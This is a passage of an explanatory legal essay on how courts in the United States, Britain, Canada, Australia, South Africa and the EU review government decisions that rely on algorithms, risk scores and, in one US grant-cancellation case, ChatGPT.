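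Rule 707 might not have helped her either. The revised draft applies only to systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which an ordinary accounting program arguably doesn't. The Justice Department's letter lists accounting software among the routine sources that should need no expert, because companies rely on it without checking every figure. The Post Office relied on Horizon in the same way. A rule limited to AI could require careful proof of a machine-learning model's output while admitting a faulty ledger as an ordinary business record.

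Putting the burden on prosecutors also achieves little if the defence can't examine the evidence. Companies that sell forensic software often claim that its source code is a trade secret. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court let the maker of TrueAllele keep its code from a man charged with murder, because he had not shown that he needed it to test the program. In *State v. Loomis*, trade secrecy also limited what the defendant could learn about a risk score used at sentencing rather than at trial.

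A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view of the same program in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It held that if the state chose to rely on novel software, the defendant was entitled to examine the code under a confidentiality order. That seems the better rule. The order protects the company from competitors, and a prosecutor who finds the terms unacceptable can do without the evidence. Defendants in *Chubbs*'s position have to explain what is wrong with a program before they can look at it. Subpostmasters faced much the same problem under the English presumption.

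TrueAllele's developer argued that validation studies were a better test than reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code, which it estimated would take eight and a half years. Testing is the better way to measure an error rate, but code can reveal things that published tests don't. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, who later served on the committee that drafted Rule 707, ordered New York City's crime laboratory to give the defence the code of its own DNA program. The defence's expert found that the program, which the laboratory had already used in more than 1,000 cases, sometimes dropped data from its calculations without notifying the user.

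Few defendants can pay for a review like that, even when a court allows it. Independent researchers could test a program once, and every later defendant could use the results. The committee's draft note would have judges consider whether such researchers can get a licence to run the system, so a developer that refused to grant one would make its product harder to use in court.

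## How do American courts review agency decisions that rest on an algorithm?

A government agency can usually act on its software's output without first persuading a judge that the software is reliable. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't govern most agency hearings, and many agency decisions involve no hearing at all. Courts review the decision afterwards if somebody sues. Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". People can also argue that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, and so far those arguments have worked better against decisions that rely on algorithms.

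### Reasons and predictions

The leading case on arbitrary decisions is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers were planning to install automatic belts that people could detach, and the agency doubted that enough people would use them. The Supreme Court held that the agency had not justified its decision, because it had never considered requiring airbags alone and had overlooked that an automatic belt protects people until somebody detaches it.

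An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers can't defend it later with new ones. An agency that stops a benefit and says only that software flagged the claim hasn't explained why the suspicion was justified.

Earlier the same month, the Supreme Court had been far more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation, although no permanent storage site existed. The Court unanimously upheld the instruction, saying that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

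An agency could quote that sentence to defend almost any predictive model. But the commission had stated its assumption openly, discussed the uncertainty, and made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere that helped offset it. An agency that bought a model without learning its assumptions can't do any of these things.

### What *Loper Bright* left in place

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. The Supreme Court read the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) as requiring courts to decide questions of law themselves but to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate". A court then checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly.

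Suppose a statute tells an agency to decide disability claims on "medical evidence", and the agency uses a model that predicts disability partly from people's shopping records. The judge would defer to the agency on whether the model predicts disability well enough, because that is a question of fact. But whether shopping records count as medical evidence is a question of law, which the judge would answer without deferring, so the agency could lose the case even if its model is excellent.

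The Supreme Court restated the lenient side of this division in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court wanted the board to say more about the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent and told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's choices about what to study and in how much detail, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

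Agencies will probably cite *Seven County* when someone challenges their software, but it is an imperfect precedent. The environmental statute in that case requires an agency to study a project's consequences but doesn't dictate the agency's decision. The board had also written thousands of pages of analysis that a judge could read, while a fraud score rarely comes with a readable analysis.

### Can a learned model fail the test for computer models?

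Judges have reviewed agencies' computer models for decades, mostly in environmental cases. They reject a model only if it bears no rational relationship to what it is supposed to represent. That is hard to prove, but the chemical industry did so in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994). The Environmental Protection Agency had used a general model of how gases spread through the air to help classify an industrial chemical as high-risk, even though the chemical is a solid at room temperature. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the agency had not justified applying the model to the chemical.

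The same court also requires an agency to explain a model's assumptions and methods and, if someone challenges them, to provide a "full analytical defense". In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2001), the EPA had predicted how much fuel power plants would burn in 2007, but plants in some states were already burning more than the predicted amount. The court sent the matter back because the EPA had not explained the mismatch.

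A learned model may contain no assumption about gases for a lawyer to find. Such a model could also hardly ever fail the test, taken literally, because training fits the model to data. Even a model that predicts only slightly better than chance bears some relationship to the data.

The test is more useful if judges compare the model with the question the agency has to answer. Engstrom (2024) reports in *The Automated State* that some adjudicators at the Social Security Administration grant disability benefits 10% of the time and others 90%. A model trained on their past decisions would learn to predict what adjudicators do rather than who is disabled. It could score well in testing and still reproduce arbitrary differences between adjudicators. A court can require the agency to defend the choice to train the model on those decisions, just as it would require the agency to defend an assumption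 about gases.

A court can also compare a model's predictions with actual results, as in *Appalachian Power*, without understanding how the model works. This would help even with a language model, which a company has usually trained on vast amounts of text without the agency's task in mind. The agency may know nothing about the training data, but it can run the model on a few hundred cases that experts have already decided. If it never did so, it has no technical judgement of its own for a court to defer to.

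### Disability budgets, teacher scores and home care

People challenging state and local algorithms have had more success by attacking the procedure. The Constitution forbids the government to take away someone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a benefit counts as property if the law entitles the person to it. The government must normally tell the person what it is doing and why, and give them a fair chance to object. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), judges decide how much procedure is necessary by weighing what the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much that safeguard would burden the government. Technical expertise is less of a defence here, because the agency still has to give the person reasons even if its model is accurate.

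*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state used a formula to set each person's annual budget for care outside an institution, based on an assessment of their needs. When many budgets fell sharply, the state refused to disclose the formula, which it called a trade secret. A court ordered disclosure, which revealed that the developers had discarded about two-thirds of their original records because of errors and gaps. The remaining records might therefore not have represented the people whose budgets the formula set.

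In 2016, Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He also faulted the notices and the appeals process. He ordered the state to test the formula regularly and to make sure people had someone suitable to help them appeal.

The Houston school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS that compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with that of pupils across Texas. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the code secret, and neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. The district said it would not promptly correct even a known clerical error, because a new analysis would be expensive and might change everyone else's score.

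The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected its argument that the scores were too irrational for the district to use. He wrote that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", but he let the teachers go to trial on whether they had a fair chance to challenge their scores. He accepted that SAS could keep its algorithm secret, and said that if a secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, the remedy was to stop the district from using it. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

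Arkansas's highest court decided the state's home-care case on a different ground from these two, though the three are often grouped together. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to set how many hours of help a disabled person received each week. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to more than 280 assessment questions. One woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32. The litigation revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly and failed to account for diabetes.

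In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that protected the plaintiffs from these cuts. The court found that the plaintiffs were likely to show that the state had broken its own rulemaking law by not properly telling the public that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. A trial judge struck down the rule the next year. The state could still have adopted the algorithm again after giving proper notice. But a public consultation might have exposed the errors before anyone lost care.

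Winmill was the only one of these judges to hold that the tool itself was too unreliable. The cases are also weak evidence of how courts would handle machine learning. Engstrom points out that many of the benefits systems that failed were if-then rules that someone could print out and follow without knowing how to program. Idaho's formula and Houston's scores came from conventional statistics. Smith's objection that nobody outside the company could check a score would, though, apply at least as strongly to a machine-learning model.

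### Humanities grants and ChatGPT

The most important ruling so far on a federal decision made with a language model came in May 2026, when Judge McMahon (2026) held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Two men in their twenties from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were responsible for the cancellations. Neither had experience in government or with grants.

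The endowment's staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox used ChatGPT to look for connections that the staff had not found. He pasted in the short description of each grant and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". He told ChatGPT to begin its answer with yes or no and keep it under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the applications.

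ChatGPT answered yes for an exhibition about whaling because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. It also answered yes for the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, New York, and the preservation of Boston Pops recordings. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but told Fox, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. McDonald didn't know a chatbot had written the rationales, and when lawyers later showed him some of them, he agreed they made no sense.

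McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, although the case seems well suited to *State Farm* review. The Supreme Court had suggested in two emergency orders in 2025 that APA claims over cancelled grants may belong in the court that hears claims for money under government contracts. McMahon ruled instead that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, that the government had punished people for their viewpoints and for a perceived association with the Biden administration, and that it had classified grants by race, religion, sex and other protected traits.

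The use of AI made no difference to the ruling on authority. Congress had given control of the grants to the endowment's chair, so DOGE had no authority to cancel them, even if it had read every application. ChatGPT was not essential to the free speech ruling either. In 2025, before the government disclosed its use of ChatGPT, McMahon had already found that the free speech claim was likely to succeed. Fox had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants", which does not require AI.

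ChatGPT mattered most as a source of evidence. Officials who discriminate seldom write down their reasons, but ChatGPT had written one for each grant. For a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, it wrote that the film "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox testified that he agreed with this rationale because the film was "focused on a singular race". McMahon found that hundreds of the rationales rested only on a protected trait.

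The government argued that any discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government couldn't name a single grant that he had saved after disagreeing with the answer. Other courts are likely to follow McMahon, since the opposite rule would let officials use software to make decisions that the Constitution forbids them to make.

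McMahon also held that it didn't matter whether ChatGPT had labelled a grant correctly, because the label led to cancellation either way. The case is therefore poor authority for the idea that language models are too inaccurate for government work. She suspected that ChatGPT had supplied whatever reasons Fox seemed to want, but nobody tested this in court, and the ruling didn't depend on it.

The injunction stops the government from enforcing the cancellations but doesn't order immediate payment. The federal appeals court in New York is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group.

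How the court learned about ChatGPT may matter more to future cases than the ruling. In an APA case, judges normally review a file of the documents the agency considered, which the agency compiles itself. The government at first produced 27 documents and said the file was complete. None mentioned ChatGPT, and neither did the letter quoted in the ruling, in which the endowment told recipients it was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. McMahon ordered the government to search again, and it handed over about 3,700 more documents. If she had accepted the original file, she would have reviewed the reasons in the letter without knowing how officials had really chosen the grants.

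### Does the law need to change?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks existing law can largely accommodate these tools. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argued that an agency could satisfy *State Farm* without explaining every step inside a model if it showed that it had given the model a lawful goal, used suitable data and tested the results. They pointed out that courts already defer to complicated models and that the *Mathews* test considers error rates, which may be lower for an algorithm than for an official.

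Coglianese's position is convincing for a model that an agency designed for a defined task and tested. DOGE's screening doesn't refute it, because Fox had no definition of what he was looking for and never compared ChatGPT's answers with an expert's. A judge applying *State Farm* could have rejected that process without new doctrine. The position's weak point is that a court can apply existing doctrine only to a process it knows about.

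Arvind Salem, writing in The Regulatory Review, argues that existing doctrine may be inadequate for AI. An agency cannot lawfully rely on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, but it can't know which factors a model used. The model's own explanation doesn't solve this, since it may not describe how the model reached its answer. Salem compares this to pretext, where officials give a reason that isn't the real one. He cites a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after the tool, trained on mostly male CVs, began to mark down CVs containing the word "women's".

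Salem writes that when courts review decisions by human officials, they check whether the agency followed proper procedures, and treat compliance as a sign that it reasoned properly. He doubts that courts should do the same for AI, because agencies have to use human beings but don't have to use a chatbot.

Salem's strongest point is that a model's stated reasons are less informative than a court might assume. He goes too far in suggesting that an agency considers race whenever it uses a model trained on racist social media posts, because the posts may have no effect on a particular answer. An agency can test for an effect by changing only the person's race in a file and running the model again. Finding no effect wouldn't prove that the model is fair, since it may infer race from an address, but an agency can't run even this simple test on an official's memory.

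Engstrom takes a position between the two and wants judges and lawyers to adapt ordinary administrative law. He thinks legislatures are unlikely to pass strong new rules, partly because government algorithms do good as well as harm and partly because people can't agree on what to regulate. A New York City task force spent weeks trying to decide whether its remit included Excel spreadsheets. A law that covered only machine learning would miss most of the systems that have wrongly cut people's benefits, while a broad one could cover nearly everything a modern government does.

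He wants the law to encourage agencies to examine a system while they design it and throughout its use, because one person's appeal seldom fixes a fault that affects thousands. He also warns that more procedure can slow down a government that is already cautious, and that well-funded companies are better than poor people at exploiting it.

Some of the most advanced tools help agencies choose whom to investigate, and American courts have long avoided reviewing such choices. The tax authorities are developing models that select returns for audit. A taxpayer can dispute the resulting tax bill, but will rarely get a court to examine why the model picked that return. Engstrom notes that this opacity comes from the law, not the technology, so a model that anyone could understand would not remove it.

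## How do courts in Britain and the Commonwealth review officials who follow a machine?

Judges in Britain developed the grounds for challenging public bodies case by case, with no equivalent of the US Administrative Procedure Act. Many of these grounds concern how an official reached a decision, which should help an applicant whom an official refused because of a computer's output. But when Kazim and Tomlinson examined the grounds in 2023, courts had not yet applied them to automation bias.

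### Rationality

Under rationality review, known as the *Wednesbury* test after a 1947 case, a court overturns a decision that no reasonable authority could have made. Courts also apply the test to an authority's reasoning. In *R (Law Society) v Lord Chancellor* (2018), the court quashed a cut to criminal defence solicitors' fees, partly because the minister had relied on a seriously flawed statistical analysis. An authority that relied on a badly built risk score could lose on the same ground.

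The Court of Appeal found a computerised benefit irrational in *Johnson* (2020). Software recalculates universal credit each month from the wages employers report. Four single mothers had paydays near the end of the month, and when one fell on a weekend, their employers paid early. The software then counted two months' wages in one month and none in the next, so the mothers lost an earnings allowance they could use only once a month. The government argued that an exception would disrupt an automated system, but the court held that no reasonable minister would have left the problem unsolved.

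Anyone could see that fault by comparing a payslip with a calendar. A person given an unexplained risk score cannot check it that way, and may do better with one of the older grounds of review.

### The official who rubber-stamps

Suppose a council officer never opens the doctor's letter in a woman's file and refuses her emergency housing because software rates her need as low.

Her lawyer could argue that the officer unlawfully delegated the decision. When Parliament gives a power to one person, that person generally can't hand it to another. Civil servants may decide in a minister's name under the *Carltona* principle, from a 1943 case, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Sales warns that courts may not extend this principle to software, and that a statutory power to delegate to a person may not cover a machine. *Around the Black Box* (Casale, 2021) proposes using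 *Carltona* to challenge machine-learning decisions. This argument would be easier for the woman to make because she would need to show only who made the decision, not how the model worked.

This argument is harder to make when an officer has signed the decision, but courts have previously examined whether the person who signed actually decided. Sales cites a case in which a Home Secretary acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had told a cinema to show only films approved by the British Board of Film Censors, a private body. The court held that the council had given away its power. A council that decides every housing application by a software company's score is arguably doing the same.

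An official who has discretion must also be willing to exercise it. Refusing to consider exceptions is called fettering discretion, and Kazim and Tomlinson think an official who follows a prompt without reflection may be doing this. They cite *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), in which the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had let his colleague's objection decide the matter.

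Officials can still have firm policies. Sales adds that software can make the treatment of similar cases more consistent, which courts increasingly value. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the government refused grants for any item that cost less than £25, and the House of Lords upheld the policy because officials had been willing to hear arguments for an exception. The housing officer would therefore be safer with evidence that they had sometimes departed from the rating. This ground of review doesn't help a challenger if the law gives the official no choice, as when a statute bars everyone with savings above a fixed sum.

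The unopened letter gives the woman another argument, because officials must consider the matters that a statute makes relevant. Kazim and Tomlinson say that following a prompt and ignoring everything else could break this rule, though they note that the rule's scope is limited. A court normally lets the official decide how much weight each matter deserves. If the officer had read the letter and preferred the rating, the woman would probably have to show that the preference was irrational.

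Courts also consider whether officials used an output out of context. If a council bought software to decide which applications to read first, a low rating means only that an application can wait. An officer who treats it as a reason for refusal may have relied on an irrelevant matter or made an error of fact.

### The duty to inquire

None of these grounds directly requires the council to find out whether its software works. The most promising source of such a duty is *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976). Huq (2026) explains how the House of Lords reached its decision in that case in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*.

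Tameside's council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with non-selective comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had little time to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary could overrule a council that was acting unreasonably, and he ordered Tameside's to return to the original plan.

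Lord Diplock first considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question. That question was whether the difficulties with the council's selection procedure made it unreasonable to go ahead, not whether the procedure was a good one. Lord Diplock then considered whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he hadn't established whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers, so his order was unlawful.

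Later judges made this duty easy to satisfy. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III argued that the government should have consulted more widely about where to rebury him. The court rejected the claim. It said that the authority itself decides how far to inquire, and that even if further inquiries would have been sensible, a court should intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information.

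Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. How far it must go would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system. Huq also cites *Balajigari* (2019), in which the Court of Appeal said that the wider an official's discretion, the more important it is for the official to have the relevant information. That case concerned migrants whom the Home Office suspected of dishonesty because their tax returns didn't match the earnings in their visa applications. A fraud flag is often based on the same kind of mismatch, which can have an innocent explanation.

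Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, also wants a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision. But he doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a system's recommendation, the more central the system's reliability becomes, until it is irrational to decide without information about it.

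Huq and Craig would probably agree about a council that never asked how often its software was wrong, and about one that tested the software thoroughly on its own past cases. The hard case is a council that read the seller's brochure, which reported good results in another city. A judge applying *Plantagenet Alliance* might call a local test desirable and still uphold the decision. Under a stricter standard, the judge could decide that the brochure wasn't enough. Huq's approach is easier for a trial judge to adopt because it needs no new rule, but Craig's would give claimants more protection in the cases most likely to reach court.

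A council that tested its software, learned that 40% of the ratings were wrong and used it anyway would have satisfied even a strict duty to inquire. The woman would have to argue instead that using the software was irrational.

### *Bridges* and the untested software

South Wales Police lost a case in 2020 because they had not investigated their software. The duty they breached was stricter than the one in *Tameside*. Like London's police, they used live cameras to look for people on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after the police used the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arena the following March.

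In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force on three grounds. Tomlinson (2020) explains in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* that the force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", as the right to private life requires. The rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. This failing also made the force's data protection assessment inadequate.

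The third ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their policies might disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race and sex. Bridges complained that the police had never found out whether the software was biased, although facial recognition programs were known to make more mistakes with some groups than with others. He did not claim that this software was biased.

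A lower court had said this complaint had "an air of unreality" because nobody had shown that the program was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the purpose of the duty is to make public bodies look for problems they don't yet know about.

The force also relied on what the lower court had called a "failsafe". Two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached the person. The Court of Appeal said that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers. Checking individual matches also didn't show the force whether the software was biased.

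An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and seen no sign of bias. About 98.5% of the false alerts involved people he classed as white north Europeans. The court found this insufficient because nobody knew who had walked past without causing an alert. Without that information, the false alert rate for other people could have been higher or lower than the rate for white people. For example, if the cameras had scanned 100,000 people and 99,500 were white, the 205 or so false alerts among them would be a rate of 0.2%, while three among the other 500 would be a rate of 0.6%. If only 95,000 were white, the rate for everyone else would be less than a third of the rate for white people.

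The software's manufacturer said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups, but it wouldn't release the details, which it regarded as commercially sensitive. The court accepted that the refusal might be understandable, but held that it didn't excuse the police. Their duty was "non-delegable", so they couldn't satisfy it by trusting the manufacturer.

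*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats *Bridges* as a decision about who has to test a government algorithm for discrimination. The court gave that task to the public body, which can insist on a test before it buys the software. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory published a test of this manufacturer's software for the South Wales and London forces. The laboratory found no significant differences between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, but more false alerts for Black people at looser ones. This result supports the court's view that the police could have learned more than they did.

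The judges decided for themselves whether the force had done everything it reasonably could, which is much closer to Craig's approach than to *Plantagenet Alliance*. But the equality duty covers only unequal effects, so a tool that was wrong equally often about everyone could satisfy it. The victory also had limited practical effect, because the court declared the past use unlawful but did not prohibit the cameras.

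### Canada

Canadian courts concentrate on an official's reasons. In *Canada v Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that judges should normally ask whether a decision is reasonable, and that a reasonable decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. Where the law requires reasons, the official's own reasons must justify the outcome, and it isn't enough that somebody could have justified it. The reasons must be more thorough when the consequences for the person are severe.

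Canadian immigration officers use a program called Chinook. When an applicant challenged it in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the court considered the program irrelevant. According to *Decisions made by AI* (Falco, 2025), an officer at the embassy in Turkey had refused the man a work permit because the officer wasn't satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay. The applicant called Chinook a form of AI and argued that a decision made with it couldn't be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input. The judge answered that an officer had made the decision and that the court's task was to review it.

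The ruling may well have been right about Chinook. The immigration department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays applicants' details, and says it doesn't use AI or make decisions. But courts that applied the judge's answer as a general rule would be assuming that the officer really made the decision, which a claimant may be trying to disprove.

Applicants can also rely on *Vavilov*. If the file contained strong evidence that a man would return to his job and family, and the officer's reasons ignored it, a judge could overturn the refusal without learning anything about the software. But Chinook can also supply standard wording for refusals, so a judge may be reading text that many other applicants received.

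*Virtual Insanity*, a 2019 post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect published before *Vavilov*, proposed a rule for officials who adopt a machine's conclusion. Canadian courts already treat an investigator's report as the agency's own reasons if the agency adopts it. The post argues that this works because a judge can read the report. If nobody can work out the basis of a machine's conclusion, the post argues, courts should give the conclusion little weight or forbid officials to hand the decision over to the machine. *Haghshenas* was not a good test of this proposal because the tool in that case was a spreadsheet, which anyone can read.

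### Australia

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court held that an official letter did not contain a decision. Pintarich owed tax and interest. An official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that he could settle the account with a lump sum of about A$839,000, interest included. He paid, and the tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

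Two of the three judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires someone to think about the matter, reach a conclusion and express it. The official had never considered cancelling the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the law's idea of a decision must change as computers take over work that once required human thought.

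The majority's rule in *Pintarich* is worrying for people who want to challenge an automated refusal, because a court may have nothing to review if nobody thought about the case. Some Australian statutes avoid this problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Where no such statute applies, an agency could rely on *Pintarich* to disown a letter that it allowed its software to send.

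Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, failed because it often spread people's annual income evenly over the year, regardless of when they had earned it. Between 2015 and 2019, it compared income figures from the tax office with people's benefit records. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months and then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings. The software would average her income to A$1,000 a fortnight and treat her as having earned that much while she was on benefits. The government would then ask her to repay money to which she had been entitled unless she could prove what she had actually earned, perhaps with payslips several years old.

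In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that a debt calculated in this way was invalid. The Federal Court declared that the averaged figures couldn't support a conclusion that Deanna Amato owed the money. Averaging could never establish what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, so no one had to analyse the code or an official's state of mind. The government later repaid more than A$700 million.

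The case was legally easy but came very late. Tribunal members had been rejecting debts based on averaging since 2017, but the government didn't appeal, so no court ruled on the method and the scheme continued.

### South Africa

South Africa's High Court went further in January 2025 and struck down rules that authorised automated checks. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 (about US$23) a month, which the government introduced during the Covid pandemic for adults with little or no income. People could apply only online. Software then checked whether more than R624 had entered applicants' bank accounts that month and searched for the applicants in government databases.

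In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the two organisations that sued argued that the bank check treated every deposit as income, including loans and gifts. They also said that it counted money twice when relatives passed it on. If a woman received R700 and sent R650 to her brother, both would appear to be over the limit, although they had only R700 between them. The databases were often out of date. The organisations cited research suggesting that old employment data led the system to reject about 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million of 13 million people.

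The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable test available for a grant on this scale, even if some regarded it as a "blunt instrument". Twala agreed that public money needs safeguards, but said they must be reasonable and fair and must not deliberately exclude people entitled to the grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that he declared the rules authorising the bank and database checks invalid. Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) explains that he also required the government to let rejected applicants present new evidence on appeal. Government lawyers had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow.

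The judgment records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules took effect. The Wits article attributes a fall in the number of recipients to the digital process, but the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so clerks applying them by hand would have rejected many people too. A settlement later raised the limit to R624.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyer conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. He warned that involving officials in every case would cause "administrative paralysis", since the system held about 15 million people. The Treasury's lawyer argued that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend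 public money.

Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the organisations' response that appeals failed 99% of the time. If an appeal only repeats the check without new evidence, it will usually repeat the mistake, so the government could be wrong to take this rate as a sign that the original refusals were right. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November. About eight million people were receiving the grant.

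### The tool, the official or the result

The courts in these cases looked at different things, partly because the claimants asked them to.

| Case | What the court examined | What settled the point |
|---|---|---|
| *Bridges* (Britain) | What the police knew about the tool | They had never checked it for bias |
| *Haghshenas* (Canada) | The official and the result | An officer had made the decision |
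| *Pintarich* (Australia) | The official's thinking | Nobody had decided to cancel the interest |
| *Amato* (Australia) | The result and the evidence for it | Averaged income couldn't establish a debt |
| Social grant case (South Africa) | The tool and the rules behind it | The safeguards had to be reasonable and fair |

The claimants who won had challenged a method that applied to everyone, and they didn't have to prove what any official was thinking. None of the five cases resolves the housing applicant's complaint that an official who was free to disagree with a machine simply followed it.

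Kazim and Tomlinson expect such a complaint to be hard to prove. If the officer overlooked a doctor's letter, the woman can rely on that omission without mentioning automation bias. But if she claims that officers always follow the software, she needs figures on how often they depart from it, which the council may not collect or publish. Sales adds that courts haven't settled whether a claimant must prove that the whole system is flawed. Claimants must also normally start a judicial review within three months, which leaves little time to investigate.

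Even good figures could mislead, because officers may agree with a rating without relying on it, as the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial often did. The council could test whether officers rely on the rating by hiding it in a random sample of cases. If officers refused 95% of low-rated applicants when they saw the rating but only 60% when they didn't, the woman would have strong evidence that the software was influencing decisions.

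## Does a human sign-off or an explanation make an automated decision reviewable?

A claimant can rarely prove that an official followed a machine without thinking, so legislators have tried to prevent this. Most of their laws require a person to take part in the decision or whoever uses the machine to explain its output. Either safeguard should help a court by giving it a person's judgement to examine or stated reasons to test, although the official may have signed without judging the case and the explanation may be wrong.

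### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Separate but similar rules cover the police.

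The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could buy a credit score from another company, have a clerk reject everyone below a threshold, and say that the clerk had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

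In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It reasoned that otherwise nobody could have given OQ, the loan applicant, a proper explanation, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, would have made no decision and a bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

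Public bodies that buy risk scores could face the same argument. But as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score. The CJEU didn't say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it, so a claimant would need figures on what officials do with low scores. The ruling is also a less certain guide when one agency both calculates a score and acts on it, because the judges worried about a gap between two organisations.

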